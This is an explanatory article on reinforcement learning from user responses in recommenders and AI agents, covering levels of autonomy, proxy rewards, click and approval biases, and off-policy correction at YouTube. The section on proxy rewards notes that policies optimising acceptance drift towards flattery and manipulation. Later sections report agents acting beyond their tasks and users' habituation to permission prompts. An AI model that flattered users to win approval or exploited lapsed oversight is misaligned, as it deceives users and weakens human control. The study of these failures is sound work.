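# Reinforcement learning from user responses: policies that adjust what they recommend and how much they do on their own

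## The learning loop: situation, action, user response, update

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards actions that have scored well. In many products the score comes from a person's response. For example, a music service records whether the listener skipped the song, and a delivery robot's software records whether the supervisor took over the controls. A system can learn from these responses what to recommend and how much to do before a person has to act, approve or watch. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, found only a few papers on using reinforcement learning for recommendation from 2005 to 2017, and more from 2018 on, as researchers combined the method with deep neural networks.

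### An assistant for meeting invitations

For example, an assistant might handle an office worker's meeting invitations. A colleague in another team invites her to a meeting on Thursday at three, which overlaps with time she had set aside for writing. The assistant can stay silent, suggest a reply in one line ("decline, this clashes with your writing time") and leave the rest to her, prepare the reply for her approval, or send it and tell her. She then approves, edits, cancels, answers the invitation herself or does nothing. The software turns her response into a number, uses it to adjust its rule for choosing an action, and waits for the next invitation.

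A real counterpart, which Microsoft scheduled for early-access release in late April 2026, follows rules that the user writes. In Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot*, the user types an instruction such as "Always accept meetings from my manager if my calendar is free", and Copilot, the company's AI assistant, shows a confirmation for her to approve. An assistant that learned would start without the rule and infer it from a run of accepted invitations, perhaps with an exception for Friday afternoons that she had never thought to write down.

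### Levels of autonomy

An action in this setting is a pair, $a = (x, \ell)$, where $x$ is what to do with the invitation (accept, decline, propose another time, nothing) and $\ell$ is the level of autonomy, meaning how much the assistant may do before a person must act, approve or watch. Either part can be wrong when the other is right. For example, the assistant may be right to decline but wrong to send the reply without asking.

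Engineers have graded automation like this since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and set out a ten-level scale that runs from an operator who does the whole job to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the scale by function, so that a system can have different levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The meeting assistant, for example, might read the calendar by itself but never send anything. They also stressed that automation changes the work people do, as well as removing some of it.

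Newer scales describe AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, and the paper leaves open the question of how to keep such approvals from becoming meaningless. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to sort organisations' in-house agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels.

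For a system that learns from responses, the useful scale is one that ties each level to something the person does, since that is all the software can record. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, use four such levels for delivery robots and self-driving cars. Their own names for them are no autonomy, verified, supervised and unsupervised autonomy. Applied to the invitation, they look like this:

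| Level | The assistant's part | The user's part | Response the software can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the human does it | Stays silent, or suggests a reply | Writes and sends the reply | Her own reply |
| 1: the system asks first | Prepares the reply and waits | Approves or rejects it | Approval or disapproval |
| 2: the system acts while watched | Shows the reply and sends it after ten seconds | Is at the screen and can stop it | Override, or no feedback |
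| 3: the system acts alone | Sends the reply and lists it in an evening report | Nothing at the time | None at the time |

"Send it and report" therefore covers two levels, depending on whether the report reaches her in time to stop the reply.

Designers can restrict which levels the system may use in each situation. Basich and colleagues record these restrictions in an autonomy profile, a table $\kappa(s, x)$ that lists the levels allowed for each situation $s$ and thing to do $x$. The set might be {0, 1} for declining a client's invitation and all four levels for clearing a cancelled meeting off the calendar. Some entries are legal or ethical limits, and others are cautious starting values that people may relax later.

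### State, policy, reward and return

The state, $s_t$, is the information the software has when invitation number $t$ arrives: the sender, the hour, any scheduling clash, and how many prompts the user has seen that day. It leaves out anything the software has no record of, such as an old quarrel with the sender. Basich and colleagues also include the system's last level of autonomy in the state, because the cost of acting at one level may depend on the previous level.

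The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. For the Thursday invitation, it might assign 0.7 to drafting a reply that declines and asking the user to approve it, 0.2 to suggesting that the user decline, and 0.1 to saying nothing.

The reward, $r_{t+1}$, is the number assigned to the action after the user responds. The system's designers choose the values. They might set +1 for an approval, +0.5 for an approval after an edit, 0 for silence and −1 for a rejection or an override. An override is any response that stops, reverses or replaces what the system is doing. Acceptance is any response that lets the recommendation or action stand, whether a click, an approval or no override. Even a simple response can be hard to score. Microsoft lists a declined one-to-one meeting among the cases its automatic rescheduling does not handle, since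 the person declining might want to cancel the meeting or find another time.

The return adds up the rewards from one point onwards, and usually counts later ones for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters, while at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward that comes ten invitations after the first still counts for about a third of its full value.

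The simplest kind of update keeps a running estimate, $Q(s, a)$, of the reward each action brings in each state, and moves it a small step towards every new result:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Suppose the estimate for preparing a decline when an invitation conflicts with writing time is 0.60, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. If she approves the draft, the estimate rises to 0.64. If she then rejects the next one, it falls to 0.476, a change about four times as large. The difference arises because the designers scored a rejection as −1. A different score would make the assistant more or less cautious, even if she responded in the same way.

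### When today's action changes tomorrow's user

The update above looks only at the reward that follows each action. A learner of this kind is a contextual bandit: it picks one action per situation, sees only that action's reward, and ignores any effect on later situations. (The name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine; the context is the state.) *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, expresses the assumption as an equation. In the notation used above,

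$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1}),$$

so the next situation is a fresh draw that neither the last situation nor the last action influences. Its standard example is online advertising, where the page a visitor is reading is the state and the choice of advertisement is the action.

Health researchers use bandits too. Some older trials sent reminders by fixed rules, while more recent ones let an algorithm revise the rules as participants respond. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm for an app-based mHealth* (2025) describes a trial in which a contextual bandit chooses app notifications meant to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The bandit assumption that one notification doesn't affect responses to later ones is probably a simplification, since a patient who has just had three reminders may be less willing to read a fourth.

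When that kind of effect matters, the problem becomes a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from one state to the next after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. Lin and colleagues describe recommendation as an MDP in which the state is the sequence of items the user has interacted with, the action is the next item to recommend, and the reward comes from the skip, click or purchase that follows. They exclude bandits from their survey as distinct from full reinforcement learning.

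A small example shows why the difference matters. One unimportant invitation arrives each day, and the user is either attentive or tired of prompts. The assistant can prompt her with a suggestion or stay silent.

- Prompting her when she is attentive earns 0.6 on average, and with probability one half she is tired of prompts the next day.
- Prompting her when she is tired earns 0.1, and she stays tired.
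- Silence earns nothing. An attentive user stays attentive, and a tired one has an even chance of recovering by the next day.

Prompting the user gives a reward of 0.6 on days when she is attentive and 0.1 on days when she is tired, while not prompting gives 0. A contextual bandit compares only these immediate rewards, so it prompts her every day. She ends up permanently tired, and the reward is 0.1 a day. If a policy prompts her only when she is attentive, she is attentive half the time and the reward averages 0.3 a day.

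To find the second policy, a learner has to value states as well as rewards. The value of a state is the best expected return from there on, and it satisfies

$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s') \Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the solution is 3.3 for the attentive state and 2.7 for the tired one. In the tired state, prompting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.53, while silence is worth 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7, where 3.0 is the average of the two values. Silence is therefore the better choice, although it brings no reward that day. Always prompting returns only about 1.9 from an attentive start. If $\gamma$ is below one third, future rewards are discounted so heavily that prompting a tired user becomes the better choice.

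Working notification systems model the same effect. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a system for millions of users, in which the state includes how many notifications each user has recently received and how long ago the user last visited. The reward combines predicted clicks with actual later visits, and a penalty on volume guards against fatigue. *MARBLE* (2025) simulates push notifications to users who each occupy one of four states of engagement, and the controller may contact only some of them at each step. It treats this as a restless bandit problem, which is sequential despite its name because the users' states change over time.

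The main reason to still choose a plain bandit is that it is easier to train. A sequential learner needs more data because it has to work out which of many earlier actions deserves credit for a later reward. *Adaptive User Journeys in Pharma E-Commerce with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which concerns an app for the pharmaceutical trade, reserves the full MDP, or some other treatment of long-term credit, for problems such as medical treatment where short-term and long-term goals have to be reconciled. For invitations, the right choice probably depends on the action. Sorting a list of suggested times may have little effect on the user the next day, but interrupting her or sending replies in her name does affect her.

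### Where the responses come from

A policy can learn from two kinds of data. On-policy data are responses to actions chosen by the version of the policy being updated. Logged data are responses to actions chosen by an earlier version or a set of hand-written rules. Logged data take little effort to collect and expose nobody to an untested policy, but they contain only users' responses to what the old system did. If an assistant always asked the user before answering clients, its log holds thousands of approvals but no reactions to replies sent without asking.

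The same gap exists in live learning, where the software can record how the user responded to the draft it showed, but not how she would have responded if it had shown nothing. The remedy is exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn their effects. The ε-greedy method picks an action at random in a small share of cases, say one invitation in twenty, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Upper-confidence-bound methods favour actions whose estimates are still uncertain, and Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is best, given the data so far.

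The user bears the consequences of these trials. A bad suggestion wastes a moment of her attention, but a trial at level 3 may commit her to a meeting she would have refused. Basich and colleagues therefore require the system to get a person's permission before it explores a level that the autonomy profile does not yet allow.

### The measured response and the wanted benefit

The loop's central difficulty is that it needs a numerical reward soon after each action. The user wants a working week with useful meetings and enough time left over, which nobody can measure within seconds of a reply, and perhaps not at all. Approval is immediate and easy to record, so designers use acceptance as a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the benefit to the user. The policy then moves towards whatever raises acceptance, including flattery and manipulation in a chatbot.

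## What an acceptance, an edit, an override or silence reveals

A music service that scores every finished song as +1 gives the same reward whether the listener liked the song or had left the room. How much a policy can learn from a response depends on what else could have caused it. The table lists ten responses that software can record, how soon each arrives, and what commonly distorts it.

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | What distorts it |
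|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Interest in an item the user noticed | Seconds | Position in the list, misleading titles |
| Dwell time | Time spent on an item | When she moves on | Length of the item, an unattended screen |
| Tab press | Willingness to insert suggested code | Seconds | Habit, edits that follow at once |
| Approval | Permission for one action | Seconds, or when she gets back to her desk | Fatigue, prompts that hide the effects |
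| Edit | The gap between the draft and what she wanted | Minutes to hours | Errors she misses, changes of taste |
| Undo | Regret about a finished action | Minutes to days | Actions that are awkward to reverse |
| Override | Objection to an action under way | While the action runs | Whether she is watching, reasons unrelated to quality |
| Complaint | Open dissatisfaction | Any time, usually never | Few people complain |
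| Silence | Nothing definite | After a time limit the designers choose | Contentment, inattention and giving up look alike |
| Return visit | Continued use | Days or weeks | Habit, need, lack of an alternative |

### Clicks and the order of the list

People click only on what they have looked at. For ranked lists such as search results, *Marginal-Certainty-aware Fair Ranking Algorithm* (2022) expresses this as a product:

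$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{relevant}) \times P(\text{examined})$$

Users are less likely to examine an item the further down the list it appears, and below some rank they have no chance of examining it. The system gets responses only to items it showed, which is called the selection problem. Designers can reweight logged clicks to correct for a small chance that the user saw an item, but reweighting can't recover responses to items the user had no chance of seeing.

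Position also affects what people do after they have looked. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) adds trust bias, which means that users sometimes click a highly ranked item against their own preference because they trust the ranking. If $R_d$ is the probability that a user prefers item $d$, the chance of a click at position $k$ is

$$P(\text{click} \mid d, k) = \alpha_k R_d + \beta_k,$$

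where $\beta_k$ is the chance of a click from someone who does not prefer the item and $\alpha_k$ is how much preferring it adds. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.2 at the top of the list, and they are 0.3 and 0.02 in fifth place. An item that 30% of users prefer then gets clicks from 38% of them at the top, while an item that 60% prefer gets clicks from only 20% in fifth place. A policy trained on raw clicks would leave the weaker item on top, where it would go on collecting clicks. If the meeting assistant offers three alternative times, the one it lists first probably has the same advantage.

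### Dwell time

Clicks mean much less in short-video apps because the videos start automatically, as *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out. Platforms instead use watch time, which they can record every time a video is shown, without any effort from the viewer. Its best-known flaw is that long videos get more watch time whether or not people like them. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) corrects for this by converting each watch time into two percentiles, one among all viewers' watch times for that video and one among that user's watch times for all the videos they have seen.

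A short watch time is also weak evidence of dislike. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) compared user-reported videos with unreported ones and found that the most common watch time was near zero in both groups. Across the data, 21% of interactions had no watch time.

The most direct check is to ask people. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey in the video feed that asked viewers how well the video just shown matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest marked a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The rules also missed more than half of the videos that viewers did call a match. A model trained on the survey answers raised agreement on predicted matches to 63.2%.

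### Tab presses, edits and undos

In code completion, the editor shows a suggestion in the text and the programmer presses Tab to insert it. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 programming students an editor extension that recorded what they did after inserting a suggestion. The average student kept 17.1 suggestions as they were, edited 17.7 straight away and deleted 0.6. A log of Tab presses alone would therefore show about 35 acceptances per student, even though the student immediately edited half of them.

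The extension also planted wrong suggestions, such as a line that counts down where the student needed to count up. Students who kept a larger share of suggestions also accepted a larger share of the planted errors, with a correlation of 0.73. Some correlation is expected, since someone who accepts everything accepts the errors too. But a careful student could have accepted many good lines and still rejected the bad ones, and the high correlation suggests that few did. Time spent looking at a suggestion predicted much less well who would catch the errors (−0.26).

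Acceptance also depends on the person. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted a higher share of past suggestions tended to accept more of the new ones. A learner that pools everyone's responses may therefore credit a suggestion for an acceptance that came from the user's habit.

Rejections also need careful interpretation. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a cancellation only if the developer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, and treats continued typing separately. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) counts any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal. Such a rejection may show that the suggestion came at a bad moment, but it can hardly be a judgement of the code.

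An edit carries more information than a yes or no because the software can compare the draft with the final version. It also takes longer to arrive. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, and traced which lines ended up in a commit (a saved change to the project). Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% survived into a commit. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code and 55.9% where human and agent both contributed. The higher share could mean better code or less checking. An automated scan found 0.47 new security problems per thousand lines in the commits that agents wrote almost alone and 0.15 in the shared ones, which gives some support to less checking, although the tasks may also have differed.

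An undo is stronger evidence of a mistake than most edits, but people undo things only when it is easy. If the meeting assistant has wrongly declined an invitation and the colleague has read the refusal, the user may choose to miss the meeting rather than explain what happened, and the software then records no objection.

### Overrides and complaints

Users override an agent for several reasons, and disapproval is only one of them. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 user interruptions of its coding agent, Claude Code, by cause. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone, and in another 5% the user had changed their requirements. Many designers would score an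 override as −1, which in those last two cases would lower the estimate for actions that had worked.

Counting overrides also misses most objections. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, but in about 46% they let it finish and then objected in their next message. A policy that learned only from interruptions would learn from roughly a tenth of the objections. Even a refusal can be ambiguous, since a developer who blocks a command may object to that command or to the whole approach. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that permission systems let users say which they mean.

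Complaints are clearer but scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of chatbot users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Rare signals like these can still be used to calibrate more common ones. In a study on Twitter, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) assumed that a user who clicks "See less often" on a tweet did not value it, and used that assumption to estimate how strongly other behaviour indicates value. In its estimates, a retweet was better evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was better evidence than a click.

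Complaints in ordinary conversation are harder to learn from. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a chatbot improves when its training includes what users said was wrong as well as whether they were unhappy. Including what they said helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Silence and return visits

Most failures draw no complaint. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Only 12% of the failures were plainly visible. Many of the conversations had a single user message, so the user had no chance to complain, but even in longer exchanges 50% of failures were invisible.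 Four newer models failed far less often on 2,000 of the same opening questions, but the great majority of their failures were still invisible.

Silence can also mean that the user gave up, and some groups give up more often than others. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users who appeared to be novices abandoned 19% of the Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. If designers score abandoned sessions as zero, the policy learns less from the groups that give up more often, even though it serves them worst.

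A return visit is less likely than a click to be a reflex, but it comes days later and follows many actions. Dividing the credit for it equally among those actions is probably wrong. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), on short-video feeds, cites research that models users' returns using the peak and the end of a session, and finds that some videos matter far more than others.

### Approvals and habituation

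A coding agent can ask the developer for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate could come from people who read every prompt. Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would block a dangerous command. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands (143 of 1,053). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

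Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and real users may do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation, in which people stop attending to a warning after many harmless repetitions.

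Independent surveys support this. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Even among those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest.

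People can do better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised 18 everyday actions by an agent, 7 of which went beyond the task. Participants who ruled on every action approved about 40% of those seven. They had less chance to become habituated because there were few prompts and many of them concerned actions that went beyond the task.

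The gap between prompts and plans has several likely causes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while the typical permission prompt is a single line containing a raw command. That line may not show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command to run a setup script, where approving the command also approves whatever code the script contains. Users also care more about plans. Anthropic estimates that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Users may therefore reject a plan more often because they want something else done than because they think it is dangerous.

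### How much evidence an approval carries

Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of what a policy can infer from an approval. The odds that a command is safe, once the user has approved it, are

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{dangerous})} \times \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{dangerous})}.$$

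If the approval rate is 97% for safe commands and 86.4% (100 minus 13.6) for dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. A rejection multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, the probability of danger falls to about 0.9% after an approval and rises to about 4.4% after a rejection.

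The result is an illustration, because the 97% rate covers all prompts shown to real users, while the 86.4% rate comes from paid testers who each saw one planted command. If real users caught half of all dangerous commands, an approval would roughly double the odds of safety, and the probability of danger would fall to about 0.5%.

With the original figures, a rejection carries about thirteen times as much evidence as an approval, measured by the logarithm of the factor by which each changes the odds. Scoring approvals +1 and rejections −1 gives them equal weight. Approvals also become weaker evidence as prompts are repeated. After 50 prompts, when testers blocked only 5% of the dangerous commands, an approval multiplies the odds of safety by just 1.02, if the approval rate for safe commands stays at 97%. A policy that stopped asking because of fifty approvals in a row would be relying on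 the approvals that carry the least evidence. Salerno and colleagues likewise advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

### What remains when the system stops asking

The more a system does alone, the fewer responses it gets. On the four-level scale of Basich and colleagues, the system stops receiving approvals once it no longer asks before acting, and stops receiving overrides once nobody is watching. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) adds that the system always gets an answer when it asks, so asking before acting is the only level at which silence never has to be interpreted.

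If the meeting assistant starts sending replies without asking, it loses the daily approvals that justified the change and gets only the occasional undo or complaint. If the user's priorities then shift, it may keep declining the wrong meetings until she reads an evening report closely. The approvals a system still collects are also a selected sample. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, so the 97% covers only the commands that still triggered a prompt.

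However, users who approve fewer actions can still oversee the agent closely. Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Over the same period, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A user who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, since she can refuse the step before it happens. With auto-approval, she has to watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong, and the rising interruption rate suggests that many experienced users do so.

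Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the product's default settings push newcomers towards approving every action. Software is also unusually easy to test and review, so the pattern may not apply to law or medicine. The survey by Wu and colleagues is less encouraging, because developers who gave agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards and tended to approve prompts with less scrutiny. Some users who stop approving each action are probably watching closely, while others have stopped looking. An hour without an override looks the same in both cases unless the software also records whether the agent's output was on the screen.

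## Learning which recommendation to make

After designers assign a value to each response, the software must learn which recommendations get the most valuable responses. Contextual bandits are the simplest algorithms for this task, and an early test on a news page shows how they divide their choices between proven and untried options.

### Bandits on a news page

In 2009 a panel on Yahoo's front page featured one story at a time, from a small pool that editors picked and refreshed every hour. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated the choice of story as a contextual bandit, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The state $x$ was a list of six numbers. Five measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was a constant. Their algorithm, LinUCB, models a story's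 chance of a click as a weighted sum of these numbers, with unknown weights for each story.

1. For each story $a$, store a matrix $A_a$, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector $b_a$, which starts at zero.
2. When a visitor arrives, estimate each story's weights as $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$.
3. Score each story by its estimated reward plus an uncertainty bonus, and show the story with the highest score.
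4. Observe the reward $r$, then add $x x^\top$ to $A_a$ and $r x$ to $b_a$ for the story shown.

The score is

$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}.$$

The second term is the bonus. It shrinks as the story collects responses from similar visitors, and $\alpha$ sets its size.

If $x$ is just the constant 1, all visitors look alike, and a story with $c$ clicks in $n$ showings has an estimate of $c/(n+1)$ and a bonus of $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a story with 10 clicks in 99 showings scores 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. A newer story with no clicks in 3 showings scores 0 + 0.15, so LinUCB shows the newer one. If the next two visitors don't click on it, its score drops to 0.12 and LinUCB shows the older story again. With real visitor features, the bonus also depends on who is visiting. A story that thousands of sports fans have seen can still have a large bonus for a visitor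 who is unlike them.

Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses random draws instead of a bonus. Li and colleagues point out that their estimate has a Bayesian reading, in which the plausible weights for a story follow a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta_a$ and covariance $A_a^{-1}$. Thompson sampling can draw from that distribution:

1. For each story, draw one set of weights $\tilde\theta_a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta_a$ and covariance $v^2 A_a^{-1}$, where $v$ sets the spread.
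2. Show the story with the highest $x^\top \tilde\theta_a$.
3. Update $A_a$ and $b_a$ as in LinUCB.

In the example, with $v = 0.3$, the older story's draws centre on 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the newer story's centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The newer story has the higher draw about one time in four, so it gets about a quarter of the visits until more responses arrive. LinUCB would give the newer story every visit until its score fell. Choosing randomly also helps later, because the log then holds responses to both stories.

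Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on about 36 million logged visits in which Yahoo had picked the stories at random. It earned 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy learner that didn't use visitor features. Most of that gain came from the features, since an ε-greedy learner that used them gained 10.8%. LinUCB's exploration bonus mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, LinUCB gained 12.0% and the ε-greedy learner with features only 2.3%. A version of LinUCB that shared some weights across stories, so that a click on one story also updated its estimates for others, gained 20.1%.

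### Adjusting the policy directly

LinUCB scores every story at every visit, which becomes slow with the millions of items on a video site. Like any contextual bandit, it also ignores how a recommendation affects later situations. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, adjusts the policy's probabilities directly and can learn from the whole return.

The policy gives each item a number $z_a$, usually the output of a neural network that reads the state, and converts these numbers into probabilities:

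$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

For a single decision, the expected return is $J = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, G(a)$, where $G(a)$ is the return that follows action $a$. Learning means moving the network's parameters in the direction that raises $J$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, that direction is

$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, G(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

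This gradient is an average over the actions the policy itself takes, so the software can estimate it by acting and recording the return. It then takes a small step along $G(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$.

Suppose the meeting assistant gives a probability of one third each to accepting, declining and proposing another time. It declines, the user approves, and the return is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the number for declining rises by 0.067 and the other two each fall by 0.033. The probability of declining rises from 33.3% to 35.6%.

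Single returns are noisy, so designers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from each one. When the actions come from the current policy, this makes the steps vary less without changing the expected step. Lin and colleagues describe actor-critic methods, in which a second model, the critic, learns the value of each state and supplies the baseline. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a formula for the baseline that minimises the gradient's variance when the data come from a log.

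### Why logged data bias the gradient

REINFORCE needs responses to actions that the current policy chose, and a large service rarely has them. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe this problem at YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. Their system collected responses every few hours and updated its policy many times between deployments. It also learned from responses to videos that quite different recommenders had chosen.

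They illustrate the resulting bias with ten items, where item $i$ always gives a reward of $i$. The old policy, $\beta$, shows item $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$, so the worst items appear most often. Item 1 appears 18% of the time and item 10 less than 2%, and the average reward is 4.

If the software applies REINFORCE to this log without a correction, each item gets a push in proportion to its reward times how often the old policy showed it. The learner is then maximising $\sum_i \beta(i)\, i \log \pi(i)$ instead of the average reward, and the maximum lies at

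$$\pi(i) = \frac{i\,(11-i)}{\sum_j j\,(11-j)} = \frac{i\,(11-i)}{220}.$$

This policy shows items 5 and 6 most often, at 13.6% each. Item 10 gets 4.5%, the same as item 1, because its high reward only makes up for its rarity in the log. The average reward is 5.5. If the site deployed this policy, collected a fresh log and trained again, the average would rise to about 6.6, since each round multiplies an item's probability by its reward before rescaling. The average would rise more slowly if the log also held other recommenders' choices.

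The remedy is to reweight the log. For any quantity $f(a)$, including $G(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, f(a) = \sum_a \beta(a)\, \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\, f(a).$$

The left side is the average under the new policy. The right side is an average over the log, with each entry multiplied by the importance weight $w = \pi(a)/\beta(a)$, the item's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy starts by showing all ten items equally often, item 10 has a weight of 5.5 and item 1 a weight of 0.55. This tenfold difference makes up for item 10 appearing a tenth as often as item 1 in the log. The learner now increases the true average reward until it always shows item 10, which earns 10.

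As with clicks on ranked lists, reweighting can't estimate how users would respond to items the old policy never showed, so the random choices of Thompson sampling or ε-greedy are valuable.

Large weights also cause problems when rewards are noisy. As the policy converges on item 10, that item's weight approaches 55, so one lucky click would count nearly 55 times. Designers therefore cap the weights, which brings back some bias. With a cap of 20 in the ten-item example, the entries for item 10 stop gaining weight once its probability passes 36%. The policy then converges to showing item 10 about 40% of the time and item 9 about 60%, for an average reward of 9.4.

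### The corrections at YouTube

YouTube's log did not contain the probabilities with which the old recommenders chose videos. Some of these recommenders were outside the team's control, and others always made the same choice in the same state. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second output of their network to estimate how likely the mix of old recommenders was to choose each video. They also kept only the weight for the current action and ignored how the new policy would change later actions and states. This leaves a small bias but avoids multiplying many noisy ratios.

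In a live test, the corrected policy nearly tripled the share of recommendations from outside the videos the old policy chose most often. The time people spent watching did not change measurably, but the number of videos they viewed rose by 0.53%. Chen and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that people enjoyed the videos more. It could also mean that people gave up on more videos early, since they spread about the same viewing time over more of them.

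Offline results are mixed as well. *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021) found that the correction did not improve a standard measure of ranking accuracy, which rewards agreement with the log. The correction did improve a version of the measure that adjusts for how often each item appears, but only for clicks, not for purchases. The paper's explanation is that purchases were rare, so their weights were too noisy.

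A YouTube page also shows many videos at once, but the correction described so far finds the single best item. Chen and colleagues simulated a page with two slots, where one item gives a reward of 10, another gives 9 and eight others give 1. The standard correction put almost all the probability on the first item and no longer distinguished the second from the rest.

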